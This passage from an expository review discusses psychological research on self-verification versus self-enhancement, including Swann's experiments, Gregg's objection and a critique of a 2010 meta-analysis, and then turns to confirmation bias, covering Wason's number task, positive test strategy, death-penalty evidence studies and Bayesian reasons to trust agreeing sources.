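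The recordings also suggested that people with negative self-views were drawn to the favourable evaluation at first and grew wary of it afterwards. Swann's explanation is that a person only has to recognise praise to enjoy it, but needs more time and attention to tell whether it fits her self-view, because she also has to call that view to mind and compare the praise with it.

If that is right, people who can't make the comparison should choose praise whatever they think of themselves. In experiments published in 1990, Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert rushed some participants' decisions and had others rehearse a phone number while they chose. Under either kind of pressure, people with negative self-views tended to choose the favourable evaluator. When the researchers removed the pressure, the same people switched to the evaluator who shared their low opinion of themselves, which is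 good evidence for the account.

Hixon and Swann (1993), in *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit*, tested which feedback people believe instead of which they choose. They recruited 46 women who had scored in the top or bottom fifth on a test of social self-esteem and showed each woman two evaluations of her, supposedly by trainee clinical psychologists. One gave her an average of about 8 out of 10 for qualities such as likability, and the other gave her 5. The women had either 10 or 45 seconds to read both evaluations, then rated the accuracy of each on a scale from −5 to +5.

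With 10 seconds, women with negative self-views rated the accuracy of the favourable evaluation at 2.2 and the unfavourable one at −0.9. With 45 seconds, the ratings were 2.3 and 1.2. Women with positive self-views thought the favourable evaluation was much more accurate than the unfavourable one, whether they had 10 seconds or 45.

The extra time barely changed how credible the praise seemed, but it made the criticism credible. This fits the idea that people need time to consult their self-views. It fits less well with the idea that praise loses its appeal on reflection, because even after 45 seconds these women did not find the criticism more accurate than the praise. However, each group had only about a dozen women, and 5 out of 10 is fairly mild criticism.

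In a second experiment, with no evaluator to please or avoid, Hixon and Swann asked 45 women with low opinions of themselves to rate their own intelligence, looks, athletic ability, social skills and artistic ability, while a friend rated them separately. Some had to keep an eight-digit number in their heads as they did this, and the others had it on paper. The average correlation between a woman's ratings and her friend's was 0.71 for those with the number on paper and 0.43 for those memorising it. The memorising group also rated their social and artistic abilities more generously, relative to their friends' ratings, but not the other three qualities. People who are mentally busy seem unable to use part of what they know about themselves, and sometimes give a favourable answer instead.

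Swann says there may be a third step, in which people weigh the pros and cons of their options. A writer who distrusts an admiring agent might sign with him anyway because he can sell her book.

The two-step account also suggests how to praise someone who thinks badly of herself. Ashokkumar and Swann describe a 2017 study in which Kille and colleagues looked at compliments from romantic partners. People with low self-esteem tended to discount the compliments because they didn't match their self-views. But when they thought about a compliment as a remark about something specific they had done, they enjoyed it as much as people with high self-esteem did. By the same reasoning, a writer with low self-esteem should find "this line made me laugh" easier to accept than "you are gifted", because she is less likely to compare the first remark with her opinion of her talent.

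### Spouses and dating partners

A laboratory evaluator is a stranger whose opinion has few consequences, so Swann and his colleagues also studied couples. Married people rated themselves and their partners on qualities such as intelligence, then rated their relationships. UT Austin's *Work of Psychologist Featured in Washington Post* (2007) reports that people with high self-esteem felt closer to partners who rated them positively, while people with low self-esteem felt closer to partners who rated them negatively.

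Among couples who were only dating, even people with negative self-views preferred a partner who thought highly of them. Ashokkumar and Swann suggest that people who are dating mainly want to keep the relationship going, and that they want to be known as they are once they feel sure their partner will stay.

That explanation is plausible, but researchers didn't assign people to marry or date, and the two groups probably differed in other ways, such as age and how long the partners had known each other. A husband who thinks much better of his wife than she thinks of herself may also not listen to her, and she might feel distant from him for that reason rather than because he admires her.

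This preference can do serious harm. Swann points out that a spouse with a low opinion of his partner may come to reject her altogether. The preference can also undo progress made in therapy, if a patient who is beginning to think better of herself goes home to a husband who treats her with contempt.

### Bodily reactions to criticism and praise

If people want confirmation, criticism that confirms a negative self-view should bring them at least some comfort. Yet people with negative self-views generally say that criticism makes them feel bad, as everyone else does. *Consistency over flattery* (Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues, 2013) proposed that people may report the feelings they think they should have, or may not notice some of their own reactions, so the researchers measured reactions that are harder to control.

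The participants, 82 students at Berkeley and 69 at Harvard, gave a speech in a mock job interview and then answered questions. Partway through the speech, two interviewers either smiled, nodded and praised it or frowned, shook their heads and criticised it. As in earlier research, participants said they felt worse after criticism, regardless of their self-esteem.

Their blood pressure followed a different pattern. Among participants who received criticism, those with higher self-esteem had a larger rise in blood pressure during the questions. Participants with low self-esteem had somewhat higher blood pressure after praise than after criticism, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Ashokkumar and Swann write that people with negative self-views had cardiovascular reactions to praise that indicated they felt "threatened", but these figures are not strong enough to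 support that claim.

Observers who watched the Berkeley videotapes without sound saw a similar pattern. People with high self-esteem looked clearly unhappier after criticism than after praise, while people with low self-esteem looked about the same after either. At Harvard, participants finished by making a collage from felt and paper, and six artists rated its creativity. Participants with low self-esteem made more creative collages after criticism than after praise.

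The collage result is the clearest evidence here that praise can set back people with low self-esteem, though it comes from a single group of 68 students. The blood-pressure result could simply mean that people with low self-esteem were less startled by criticism because they expected it, not that they wanted it. Ayduk and colleagues acknowledge that participants with low self-esteem may have reacted coolly to the praise because they didn't believe it.

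Swann also cites a 1992 clinical study by Finn and Tonsager as evidence that confirming criticism can help people. They built warm relationships with patients and then gave them feedback that matched their self-views and was sometimes very negative. Two weeks later, these patients were functioning better and had higher self-esteem than patients who had received no feedback. This comparison can't show that the match was what helped, because the patients may have benefited from having a sympathetic person take an interest in them.

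### Gregg's objection

Gregg (2009), in *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant*, accepts that people with negative self-views often choose critics but denies that this shows they want confirmation. He explains why with a story about a duckling that is convinced it is ugly and longs to be a beautiful swan. It can spend time with one of two other ducklings. Duckling A finds it beautiful, and Duckling B finds it ugly.

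Suppose a duckling that thinks it is ugly can visit A, who disagrees, or B, who agrees, and it chooses B. Swann would infer that the duckling wants to believe it is ugly. Gregg replies that it would much rather believe A, but it thinks A is mistaken, so it can't learn anything about its looks from A's opinion. It might learn something from B's, because B could be right. If the duckling wants information about itself, it therefore has some reason to visit B and no reason to visit A.

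The argument depends on the difference between doing something and wanting to do it. People do paperwork on their free evenings because they feel obliged to. Gregg thinks people can be obliged to believe things in much the same way. A person who is sure she is gloomy has to accept that someone who calls her gloomy is right, and isn't entitled to believe someone who calls her cheerful. He calls this *raison oblige* theory ("reason obliges"), after *noblesse oblige*.

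Gregg then goes through Swann's evidence and explains most of it without a wish for confirmation:

- **Belief and choice.** The feedback people consider accurate is the feedback they choose because they are looking for accurate feedback.
- **Time pressure.** Hurried people can still tell a nice remark from a nasty one, but they can't work out which is true, so they choose the nice one.
- **Certainty and depression.** The more firmly people hold a negative self-view, the more firmly they reject praise that contradicts it. Depressed people hold theirs very firmly.
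- **Marriage.** A partner who sees me as I see myself will seem closer to me almost by definition. People also correct a spouse's false opinion of them because it is false.
- **Thinking aloud.** The published study quotes three remarks as examples of the comfort of confirmation. All three arguably say that the critic was accurate, and only one mentions feeling at ease.

He also asked people how much they wanted feedback to be true, whereas earlier studies had asked how much they wanted to receive it. In his first study, 179 participants, mostly female students, imagined receiving very flattering or very critical comments about their personalities. People with lower self-esteem found the critical comments more convincing than other people did, but they were, if anything, slightly less keen for the criticism to be true, with a correlation of about 0.2. In his second study, 141 high-school students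 and parents imagined that someone called Chris had formed an opinion of their looks or intelligence. Participants with positive and negative self-views both wanted Chris to be right if his opinion was flattering and wrong if it was critical.

Both studies have weaknesses. Participants only imagined the feedback, as Gregg acknowledges, and they may be poor judges of how they would react. Only a quarter of those in the second study thought they were unattractive, and fewer thought they were unintelligent, so the study could easily have missed a real preference among them. Swann also holds that the wish for confirmation can be unconscious, in which case a direct question might not reveal it. But anyone who relies on this defence needs indirect evidence of the wish, and the evidence from blood pressure may only show that people were less surprised.

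Gregg's argument is persuasive about experiments in which people choose something to read. It is a much weaker objection to the pragmatic reason, which he deliberately sets aside because it concerns getting on with other people rather than preserving an identity. The writer may well avoid an editor who overrates her because she dreads letting him down. Gregg's argument also doesn't easily explain why the mildly depressed people preferred an unrelated experiment to meeting an admirer. Disbelieving praise is a reason not to seek it out, but not obviously a reason to avoid it. Gregg could answer that it hurts to hear something wonderful about oneself and be unable to believe it. He gives this explanation for an unpublished study by Pinel and Swann, in which flattering feedback from a credible source made people with negative self-views anxious.

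### How to tell wanting from believing

Some later studies of self-verification are compatible with both accounts. Kille's participants discounted compliments that didn't match their self-views, and Vázquez, Gómez and Swann found in 2018 that people who received overly positive feedback about their group disparaged whoever had given it. People react in these ways when they want to protect a self-view, but also when they think somebody is wrong. Ashokkumar and Swann restated the theory in 2020 without discussing Gregg's objection.

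People's certainty about their self-views may better distinguish seeking information from seeking confirmation. Trope's research on task choice implied that someone who is already sure of an ability has little to learn from another test of it. A writer who is certain that she lacks talent should therefore find another harsh review believable but nearly uninformative. If she wanted only information, her interest in criticism should fade as she became more certain. Swann instead finds that people seek confirmation most for the self-views they are surest of.

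Gregg's supporters can reply that when an evaluator agrees with the writer, she may conclude that he is a good judge and has other things worth hearing. In most of these experiments, the evaluator did have more to offer. Giesler's participants were choosing a full report based on a summary, and participants in other experiments were choosing someone to meet. A later section considers when such trust is reasonable.

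An experimenter could remove the attraction of new information by offering people a choice between two evaluations they have already read in full, from evaluators who have nothing to add and whom they will never meet. If people with firmly negative self-views still chose to spend their time on the critical one, neither a search for information nor a wish to avoid disappointing anybody would explain the choice.

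Researchers could also change how much people need confirmation without changing what they believe about the feedback. Gregg points out that the classic experiments neither measured nor manipulated this need. A researcher could make some participants less confident that they can predict events, for example by giving them a task whose rules keep changing, and then let them choose an evaluator. If people choose critics because they need predictability, these participants should choose critics more often than people who did an ordinary task, even when both groups rate the critics as equally accurate.

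## How the wish for praise and the wish for consistency compare in strength

Researners can compare the two motives only in people with negative self-views, because praise satisfies both motives in people who already see themselves positively. Much of the evidence for self-enhancement, the wish for praise, doesn't meet this requirement. Kwang and Swann point out that Sedikides measured people's existing self-views in only one of his six studies from 1993, although other reviewers had cited the research as proof that enhancement is the strongest motive. In that one study, the effects of enhancement (r = 0.50) and verification, the wish for consistency (r = 0.46), were about equal.

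Splitting a class into halves by self-esteem doesn't isolate students with negative self-views either, because most students think fairly well of themselves, including many in the lower half. Swann and colleagues made this objection to a 1984 study of exam results by Moreland and Sweeney. For their own 1987 experiment, they recruited students from the top and bottom fifths.

### Measuring both motives in one experiment

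In that experiment, the one with the one-way mirror, each student read either a favourable or an unfavourable note about herself. To see how the statistics work, take the average score after the favourable note and subtract the average score after the unfavourable one. Call this difference A for people with positive self-views and B for people with negative self-views. Then:

enhancement = (A + B) ÷ 2

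verification = (A − B) ÷ 2

Enhancement is how much better favourable feedback does across both groups, which statisticians call a *main effect*. Verification reflects how much this advantage differs between the two groups, which they call an *interaction*. B therefore equals enhancement minus verification, so people with negative self-views lean towards praise when enhancement is larger and towards criticism when verification is larger.

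The table applies these formulas to the averages that Swann and colleagues report.

| What students rated | A (positive self-views) | B (negative self-views) | Enhancement | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the note (5 to 45) | +22.0 | −8.6 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Their own mood (0 to 89) | +12.0 | +7.9 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Liking for the evaluator | +5.9 | +2.9 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

Students with negative self-views thought the criticism was more accurate than the praise, but they were in a worse mood after reading it. The verification effect on mood was small and not statistically reliable. The effect on liking was reliable, even though both groups preferred the evaluator who praised them. A verification effect may therefore mean only that praise appealed less to people with negative self-views, not that anyone preferred criticism. It also doesn't settle Gregg's objection, because people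 can find criticism accurate without wanting it to be.

The difference in mood also depended on the order of the questions. When students rated their mood first, those who had read the favourable note scored about 15 points higher than those who had read the unfavourable one. The gap was only 5 points when they answered the questions about accuracy first. Their feelings may have faded in the meantime, or thinking about accuracy may have calmed them.

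The students with "negative" self-views averaged 46 on a self-esteem scale whose midpoint was 48, so most of them probably didn't think very badly of themselves. People with more negative self-views might also have mixed feelings about praise. *How negative self-views may interfere with building positive relationships* (2024) reports that they were in a lower mood after positive feedback than other people. The effect was small, and it doesn't show that they would have felt better after criticism.

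### What the meta-analysis found

In a 2010 meta-analysis, Kwang and Swann combined studies that measured self-views and compared reactions to favourable and unfavourable feedback. They calculated an enhancement effect and a verification effect for each study, then averaged each effect across studies, giving larger studies more weight. The indented rows show parts of the category above them.

| What researchers measured | Studies | Enhancement (r) | Verification (r) |
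|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | 25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| – Satisfaction with the feedback | 3 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| – Attraction to the evaluator | 6 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Cognitive reactions | 38 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| – Judged accuracy | 15 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Feedback seeking | 19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

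"Cognitive reactions" covers several kinds of judgment and memory. Apart from those on accuracy, the largest group of studies tested whether people attributed a result to themselves or to circumstances. In these studies, the self-serving bias appeared as an enhancement effect of 0.14, but the verification effect was larger, at 0.27. People with negative self-views were less inclined than others to take credit for success and blame failure on something else.

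People were much more satisfied with favourable feedback than with unfavourable feedback, and their self-views made almost no difference. When they judged the feedback's accuracy, their self-views mattered about as much as how favourable it was. Asking users whether a response was satisfying may therefore reward praise more than asking whether it was accurate.

Only three studies measured satisfaction, and one of them supplied 389 of the 608 participants. But all three found large enhancement effects, between 0.58 and 0.75, and verification effects close to zero. The averages for attraction are much less reliable because they depend heavily on one study. In that study of 198 people, Katz and Beach found a verification effect of 0.87, far above that of any other study in the group. Without it, the averages would be about 0.27 for enhancement and 0.23 for verification, so enhancement would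 be slightly ahead.

In the research on feedback seeking, the wish for consistency (verification) was stronger than the wish for praise (enhancement) when participants had to choose which feedback to read, at 0.32 against 0.18. When they rated how much they wanted each kind, the wish for praise was stronger, at 0.41 against 0.27. Giesler's depressed participants likewise wanted to read both the favourable and the unfavourable report, but mostly chose the unfavourable one when they could have only one.

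For feelings too, the results depend on the measure. In the mock interviews run by Ayduk and colleagues, whether the feedback matched participants' self-esteem explained almost none of the variation in self-reported feelings, but about 5% of the variation in facial expressions and posture. Whether the feedback was favourable explained more of both, about 11% and 13% respectively.

### How far to trust the averages

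Kwang and Swann conclude that enhancement has a stronger effect than verification on judgments of accuracy, although their final averages are 0.31 for enhancement and 0.33 for verification. They seem to have run the significance test on all 19 accuracy studies they found, including four they had excluded from those averages, since the test's sample size matches the full set. Across all 19, enhancement does have the larger average, at 0.27 against 0.20.

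They give reasons for each exclusion. For example, they dropped Anseel and Lievens's accuracy figures because the 389 participants had rated how useful the feedback was for improving themselves. That seems fair, but a few decisions about which studies to include therefore determine which motive appears stronger.

A more serious problem is that Kwang and Swann's tests appear to use the number of participants as the sample size, instead of the number of studies. Their *t* statistic is the average difference between the two effects divided by a measure of its uncertainty, and a value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance. In the research on feedback seeking, the average difference was −0.028, and the standard deviation across studies was 0.25. Dividing that standard deviation by the square root of 1,624, the number of participants, gives an uncertainty of about 0.006.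 The resulting *t* is about −4.5, close to the −4.46 they report.

But the standard deviation describes how much the 19 studies differ from one another. Using the standard error instead, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of 19, gives a t of about −0.5, which could easily be due to chance. The same correction gives a t of about 3 for feelings, so enhancement still has the stronger effect there. For cognitive reactions, comparing the two effects within each of the 38 studies gives a t of about −3, in favour of verification. The evidence therefore supports the broad split between feelings and beliefs, but it doesn't establish which motive matters more when people seek feedback.

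Kwang and Swann also seem to have entered some unreliable effects as exactly zero. They list the verification effect on mood in the 1987 experiment as 0.00, although the averages in the earlier table show a small effect. Eight of the 25 verification effects on feelings are exactly zero, compared with one enhancement effect. For feedback seeking, six enhancement effects and one verification effect are exactly zero. If many of these zeros were actually small effects, the averages understate the effect of verification on feelings and of enhancement on feedback seeking.

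Swann was also testing his own theory, and he co-wrote 10 of the 19 studies of feedback seeking. An independent review would be valuable, though his involvement is no reason to dismiss the results, some of which went against his theory. Researchers still rely on the 2010 meta-analysis. *Robust preferences for information that violates one's self-perception* used it to set the sample size for an experiment that began in 2021.

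### Criticism from someone who might leave

Kwang and Swann also attribute the difference between dating and married couples to the risk of rejection. They therefore divided the research on couples by how strongly a partner's poor opinion would suggest that the partner might leave. They put studies of dating couples in the high-risk group, along with studies of married couples that asked about warmth, affection or general worth. They put studies of married couples that asked about more specific qualities, such as intelligence or athletic ability, in the low-risk group. A woman has more reason to worry that her husband will leave if he thinks she is worthless than if he thinks she is bad at sports.

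When the risk was high, people were better off in their relationships if their partners thought well of them, almost regardless of what they thought of themselves. The match with their self-views mattered more when the risk was low. The last two rows of the table show these results, and both differences remain statistically reliable when studies are the unit of analysis.

The best evidence that verification effects are stronger for specific qualities than for general worth comes from two studies by Neff and Karney, who asked couples about both and recorded who divorced. The verification effects were 0.14 and 0.17 for specific qualities, and 0.03 and −0.06 for general worth. Differences between dating and married people can't explain this gap, because the same couples answered both sets of questions. The enhancement effects were all below 0.10, so these studies don't show that a higher risk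 of rejection made people care more about praise.

The two full groups of studies also measured different things, which weakens the comparison between them. Half of the high-risk studies measured satisfaction with the relationship, while the low-risk studies measured intimacy, separation or divorce. Satisfaction with feedback depends heavily on praise, so satisfaction with a partner may too, whatever the risk of rejection. Kwang and Swann acknowledge that their low-risk finding doesn't extend to marital satisfaction.

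Rudich and Vallacher tested the idea more directly in a 1999 experiment with 50 people, who thought that the evaluator who viewed them unfavourably was also likely to reject them. The usual pattern reversed, and people with negative self-views were even more drawn to the favourable evaluator than people with positive ones were. Kwang and Swann left the experiment out of their averages because nobody could tell whether participants were avoiding criticism or rejection. The result still suggests that people who choose critics in other experiments aren't looking for rejection.

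A writer with a low opinion of her talent might therefore accept "your plots are weak" from an editor who has already signed her for three books. But if the editor were still deciding whether to sign her, she might want only to hear that he liked the story.

### Asking about strengths and asking about weaknesses

The two motives can also affect different parts of the same request. *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?* (Swann, Pelham and Krull, 1989) notes that hardly anyone has a uniformly good or bad opinion of themselves. In a survey of 486 students, 80% of those with very low self-esteem rated themselves above average on at least one of five qualities, such as intelligence or social skill, and 65% of those with very high self-esteem rated themselves below average on at least one.

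The researchers then told 43 women that a computer was analysing their personalities and that they could see part of its report. The women ranked the five qualities by how much they wanted to hear about each. For each quality, they also picked two questions from a list of six for the computer to answer. Three of the questions, such as "What is this person's greatest asset at sports and games?", invited praise, and the other three were about problems.

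The main analysis covered 20 women who had rated themselves clearly high on one quality and clearly low on another. Half of them most wanted to hear about their best quality, and only 5% most wanted to hear about their worst. But on average, 1.30 of their two questions about their best quality invited praise, while 1.25 of their two questions about their worst asked about problems. This held for women with high and low self-esteem. On this pattern, a writer who is proud of her imagery and ashamed of her dialogue would rather discuss the imagery, but if the dialogue came up, she would ask what was wrong with it.

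The preference for criticism of a weakness is the less certain of these findings. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared when the researchers included women who rated even their "worst" quality fairly well. In another of their experiments, 26 students had to choose between a partner who had criticised their worst quality and one who had praised it. Sixteen chose the critic, a result that also missed the threshold. Gregg's explanation also fits, since a woman who is sure she is bad at sports may doubt that a question about her greatest sporting asset has a useful answer.

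The experiment also shows that a meta-analysis can leave out important results when it reduces a study to one pair of numbers. Kwang and Swann list its enhancement effect as 0.00. This fits the women's choice of questions, since across their best and worst qualities they asked about praise and problems almost equally often. But the figure leaves out their rankings, in which they overwhelmingly wanted to hear about their strengths.

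Sometimes neither motive predicts what people will pay for. In *Robust preferences for information that violates one's self-perception*, 58 Israeli students completed personality questionnaires and received invented scores, some close to their self-ratings and others about 30 points higher or lower. They could then give up part of a small bonus to influence which questionnaires they would take again. The students paid to avoid the questionnaires whose scores had matched their self-ratings and to retake the ones whose scores had contradicted them, above all when the score was lower than their self-rating. The researchers had predicted that the students would value matching scores, especially flattering ones.

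This may be weaker evidence against self-verification than it seems, because the students thought the low scores were inaccurate, and someone who gets a wrong result may want to retake the test to correct it. In a later experiment, the researchers tried to separate this explanation from a wish to learn. Participants again gave up money, this time for information from a valid algorithm that might contradict their self-views. All of this feedback came from questionnaires and algorithms, so participants did not risk disappointing an evaluator or losing a relationship.

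## Confirmation bias in testing and judging beliefs

The writer might welcome an assistant's agreement with her theory that editors want a twist. Self-enhancement and self-verification don't explain this, because the theory isn't about her. One common explanation is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek, interpret or recall evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds.

The definition covers seeking, judging and remembering evidence. The writer might test her theory only on stories that have twists. She might think an article that supports it is better argued than one that doesn't. And she might remember the twist stories that sold and forget the ones that were rejected. In all three cases she would be unaware of being selective. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) treats this unawareness as part of what the term usually means, so the term doesn't usually cover a defence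 lawyer who knowingly presents only the evidence that helps her client.

*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. If the writer has many twist stories to sell, she has a reason to want her theory to be true. Nickerson counts such cases as one form of confirmation bias, but he stresses that the bias also occurs when people have no preferred conclusion. In some experiments, people with little reason to care about the answer guessed the mix of coloured beads in a bag from a few draws. Drawing a bead could make them more confident of their guess even when that colour was equally likely whether the guess was right or wrong.

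### Wason's number task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that these fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. His rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

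Most students thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up in twos. A student who tries only sets that fit this rule, such as 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, will get a yes from Wason every time. Only six students got the actual rule right at their first announcement, after trying eight sets on average. Another 22 announced a wrong rule first, after trying fewer than four.

One 19-year-old tried four sets that went up in twos and announced that each number was two more than the last. When Wason said no, she tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99 and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. Her third rule was that the gaps between neighbouring numbers were equal, and her fourth was that one adds the same number each time. The second, third and fourth rules all describe evenly spaced numbers in different words. She found the answer after 17 minutes, when she tried 1, 4,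 9.

None of these students had an obvious reason to want the rule to be "add two", and they may not have been looking for confirmation either. Nickerson describes Wetherick's 1962 objection that a student who tries 3, 5, 7 may be hoping to confirm "add two" or trying to rule out "even numbers", and we can't tell which from the three numbers alone. Wason replied with further analyses and experiments in which some participants understood how to disprove a rule but many did not. Part of the difficulty may be having to invent the rules. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students consistently tried to disprove hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy when they also had to think them up.

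### When testing what you expect to work is sensible

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that Wason's students used a *positive test strategy*, which means checking cases where they expected the answer to be yes. Someone can do this while sincerely looking for mistakes in her guess, but whether she finds any depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. The table shows what would happen to a student who guesses "numbers that go up in twos" under three possible true rules.

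| True rule | She tries 1, 3, 5, expecting a yes | She tries 2, 6, 10, expecting a no |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | Yes, as expected | Yes, so her guess is wrong |
| Any three even numbers | No, so her guess is wrong | Yes, so her guess is wrong |
| Consecutive even numbers, increasing | No, so her guess is wrong | No, as expected |

Positive tests fail only in the top row, where the true rule covers everything her guess covers and much more. Wason chose his rule to produce this situation. There are a million possible sequences of three whole numbers from 1 to 100. Only 96 of them go up in twos, and all 96 fit Wason's rule that the numbers must increase, so no positive test could expose her mistake. But about 162,000 sequences fit his rule in total. If she picked sequences at random from those that don't go up in twos, about one in six would fit his rule and show her that she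 was wrong.

Outside the laboratory, people more often try to predict something rare, with a guess that picks out roughly the right number of cases. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's rule also picks out 10 people, six of whom have it. If he examines someone his rule picks out, he has a 4 in 10 chance of discovering an error. If he examines someone it clears, his chance is 4 in 990. In general, if a fraction p of cases have the property and the guess picks out the same fraction, then:

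chance that a positive test exposes an error = chance that a negative test does × (1 − p) ÷ p

When p is 1%, a positive test is 99 times as likely as a negative test to expose an error, and it is the more likely of the two whenever p is below one half. Klayman and Ha add that the two kinds of test find different errors. An employer who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should check the people her rule selects, while a doctor who fears missing a contagious disease should check the people his rule clears.

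The writer could likewise learn something by sending out twist stories. Editors reject most of what they receive, so she would soon find out if a twist wasn't enough to sell a story. But if she sent out only twist stories, she would never find out that editors also buy stories without one.

Positive testing can work even on Wason's rule if the task is worded differently. In 1980, Tweney and colleagues told participants that every set of numbers was either a "DAX" or a "MED". The DAX sets were the increasing ones and the MED sets were all the others. Participants did much better, with even fewer negative tests than usual, because they now had two rules to discover and ran positive tests of both. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are generally reluctant to find out they are wrong.

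Positive testing is also useless if the answer would be yes whether or not the belief is true. Nickerson describes experiments in which participants tested whether a stranger was an extrovert. They tended to ask questions that an extrovert would answer with a yes, and those testing for an introvert did the reverse. Some of the questions would get similar answers from both types of people, and interviewees also tend to go along with what the questioner seems to think. If the writer asks an equally obliging assistant whether editors like twists, it will say yes even if her theory is wrong.

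### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, studied how people weigh evidence on a question they care about. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reports that Lord and his colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half supporters and half opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study compared neighbouring states and the other compared murder rates over time, and the researchers varied which method went with which result. The students then rated both studies on scales from −8 to 8.

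| Average rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

This tendency to judge evidence as better when it supports one's view is called *biased assimilation*. Students first saw only a study's result, and both groups said they had moved slightly towards its finding. They then read about the study's method, criticisms of it and replies to them. After that, supporters who had read the study against deterrence said it had left them 0.7 points more in favour of the death penalty. The criticisms had apparently given them grounds for dismissing it. After both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points in favour and opponents 1.7 points against. Lord and colleagues called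 this divergence *attitude polarization*.

Edwards and Smith (1996) found a similar mechanism in two experiments on arguments. People spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Participants in the saliva experiment described earlier also examined bad news more closely.

Experts show confirmation bias too. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were biased against results that contradicted their own views.

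### Whether mixed evidence drives people apart

The claim that people move further apart after reading the same evidence is much less well supported than the claim that they rate it differently. Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed, rather than comparing their views before and after the experiment. A student who has just found fault with the other side's study may feel more convinced and report a change even if her opinion is the same as before.

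Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people in 2014. They found the same biased ratings and even larger self-reported changes, of 2.6 points among supporters and 3.1 among opponents. But they write that no replication comparing attitudes before and after has found polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), one of the groups they cite as having made this comparison, did find polarization on capital punishment when they used participants' own reports of change.

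Before-and-after comparisons cannot show that a student's view has become more extreme if she chose the most extreme answer on the scale the first time.

Guess and Coppock's main criticism is that the original experiment had no control group. All 48 students read one study on each side, so nobody could separate the effects of the two studies. Guess and Coppock ran a larger experiment in which they randomly varied how many studies on each side people read. Among people with moderate starting views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by 0.24. Among those with the most extreme views, the increase was 0.15 points, which could be due to chance, and the decrease was 0.31. People's support for the death penalty moved less than their beliefs about deterrence. No study reliably pushed people in either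 group away from its conclusion.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because people can think a study is poor and still be slightly persuaded by it.

Polarization does seem to occur sometimes. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, report that attitudes to affirmative action and gun control grew stronger between two measurements, especially among people who started with the strongest views. In part of the research, participants could choose which side's arguments to read, so some may have seen lopsided evidence (see the next section). In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao separate two changes that researchers had been counting as one. They reserve "genuine polarization" for people who go from a moderate view to an extreme one, which they found to be real but infrequent. Other people start out neutral and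 settle on a moderate view, which could just mean they have thought about the question for the first time.

### What people remember

People tend to list more reasons for their own side of a controversial issue than for the other side. Nickerson points out that their opinion may make the supporting reasons easier to remember, or they may hold the opinion because they could think of more reasons for it. In research by Perkins, Farady and Bushey, participants could give reasons for the other side when asked, so they had not forgotten them. Some people may leave out the other side because they think this makes a better argument. Baron found in 1995 that many people rate one-sided arguments above two-sided ones.

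Experiments that Deanna Kuhn published in 1989 provide better evidence about memory. She gave children and young adults evidence that conflicted with a theory they favoured and later asked them to recall both. They tended to remember the two as agreeing more than they had. Sometimes they misremembered the evidence, which protects the theory, but sometimes they misremembered the theory, which is more like giving it up without acknowledging it.

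### Why trusting a source that agrees can be reasonable

Gregg argued that people with low opinions of themselves may choose critics because they think the critics are right. A similar objection applies to biased assimilation. Someone who thinks a claim is probably true should expect good sources to agree with it more often than bad ones do, so agreement is some evidence that a source is good.

Suppose a user is 80% sure of a claim and asks a source she knows nothing about. She thinks the source is equally likely to be good, in which case it is right 90% of the time, or useless, in which case it is right 50% of the time. A good source will agree with her if the claim is true and the source is right, or if the claim is false and the source is wrong:

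0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A good source agrees with her 74% of the time, and a useless one agrees half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the source is good is 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50), or about 60%, after it agrees and 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%, after it disagrees. She is right to trust the source more when it agrees, even though she has learned only whether it shares her opinion. The table repeats the calculation for users who are more or less sure than she is.

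| How sure she is of the claim | Chance the source is good if it agrees | Chance the source is good if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 34% |
| 95% | 63% | 22% |

The effect should therefore be larger in people with firmer beliefs. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993), advanced graduate students in the sciences rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with their beliefs, and this preference was stronger in students with firmer beliefs. Koehler found the same preference among practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. The effect was larger for overall verdicts than for specific analytical judgments. This also fits the explanation, because a reader who can check a particular feature of a study has less need to infer it from the result.

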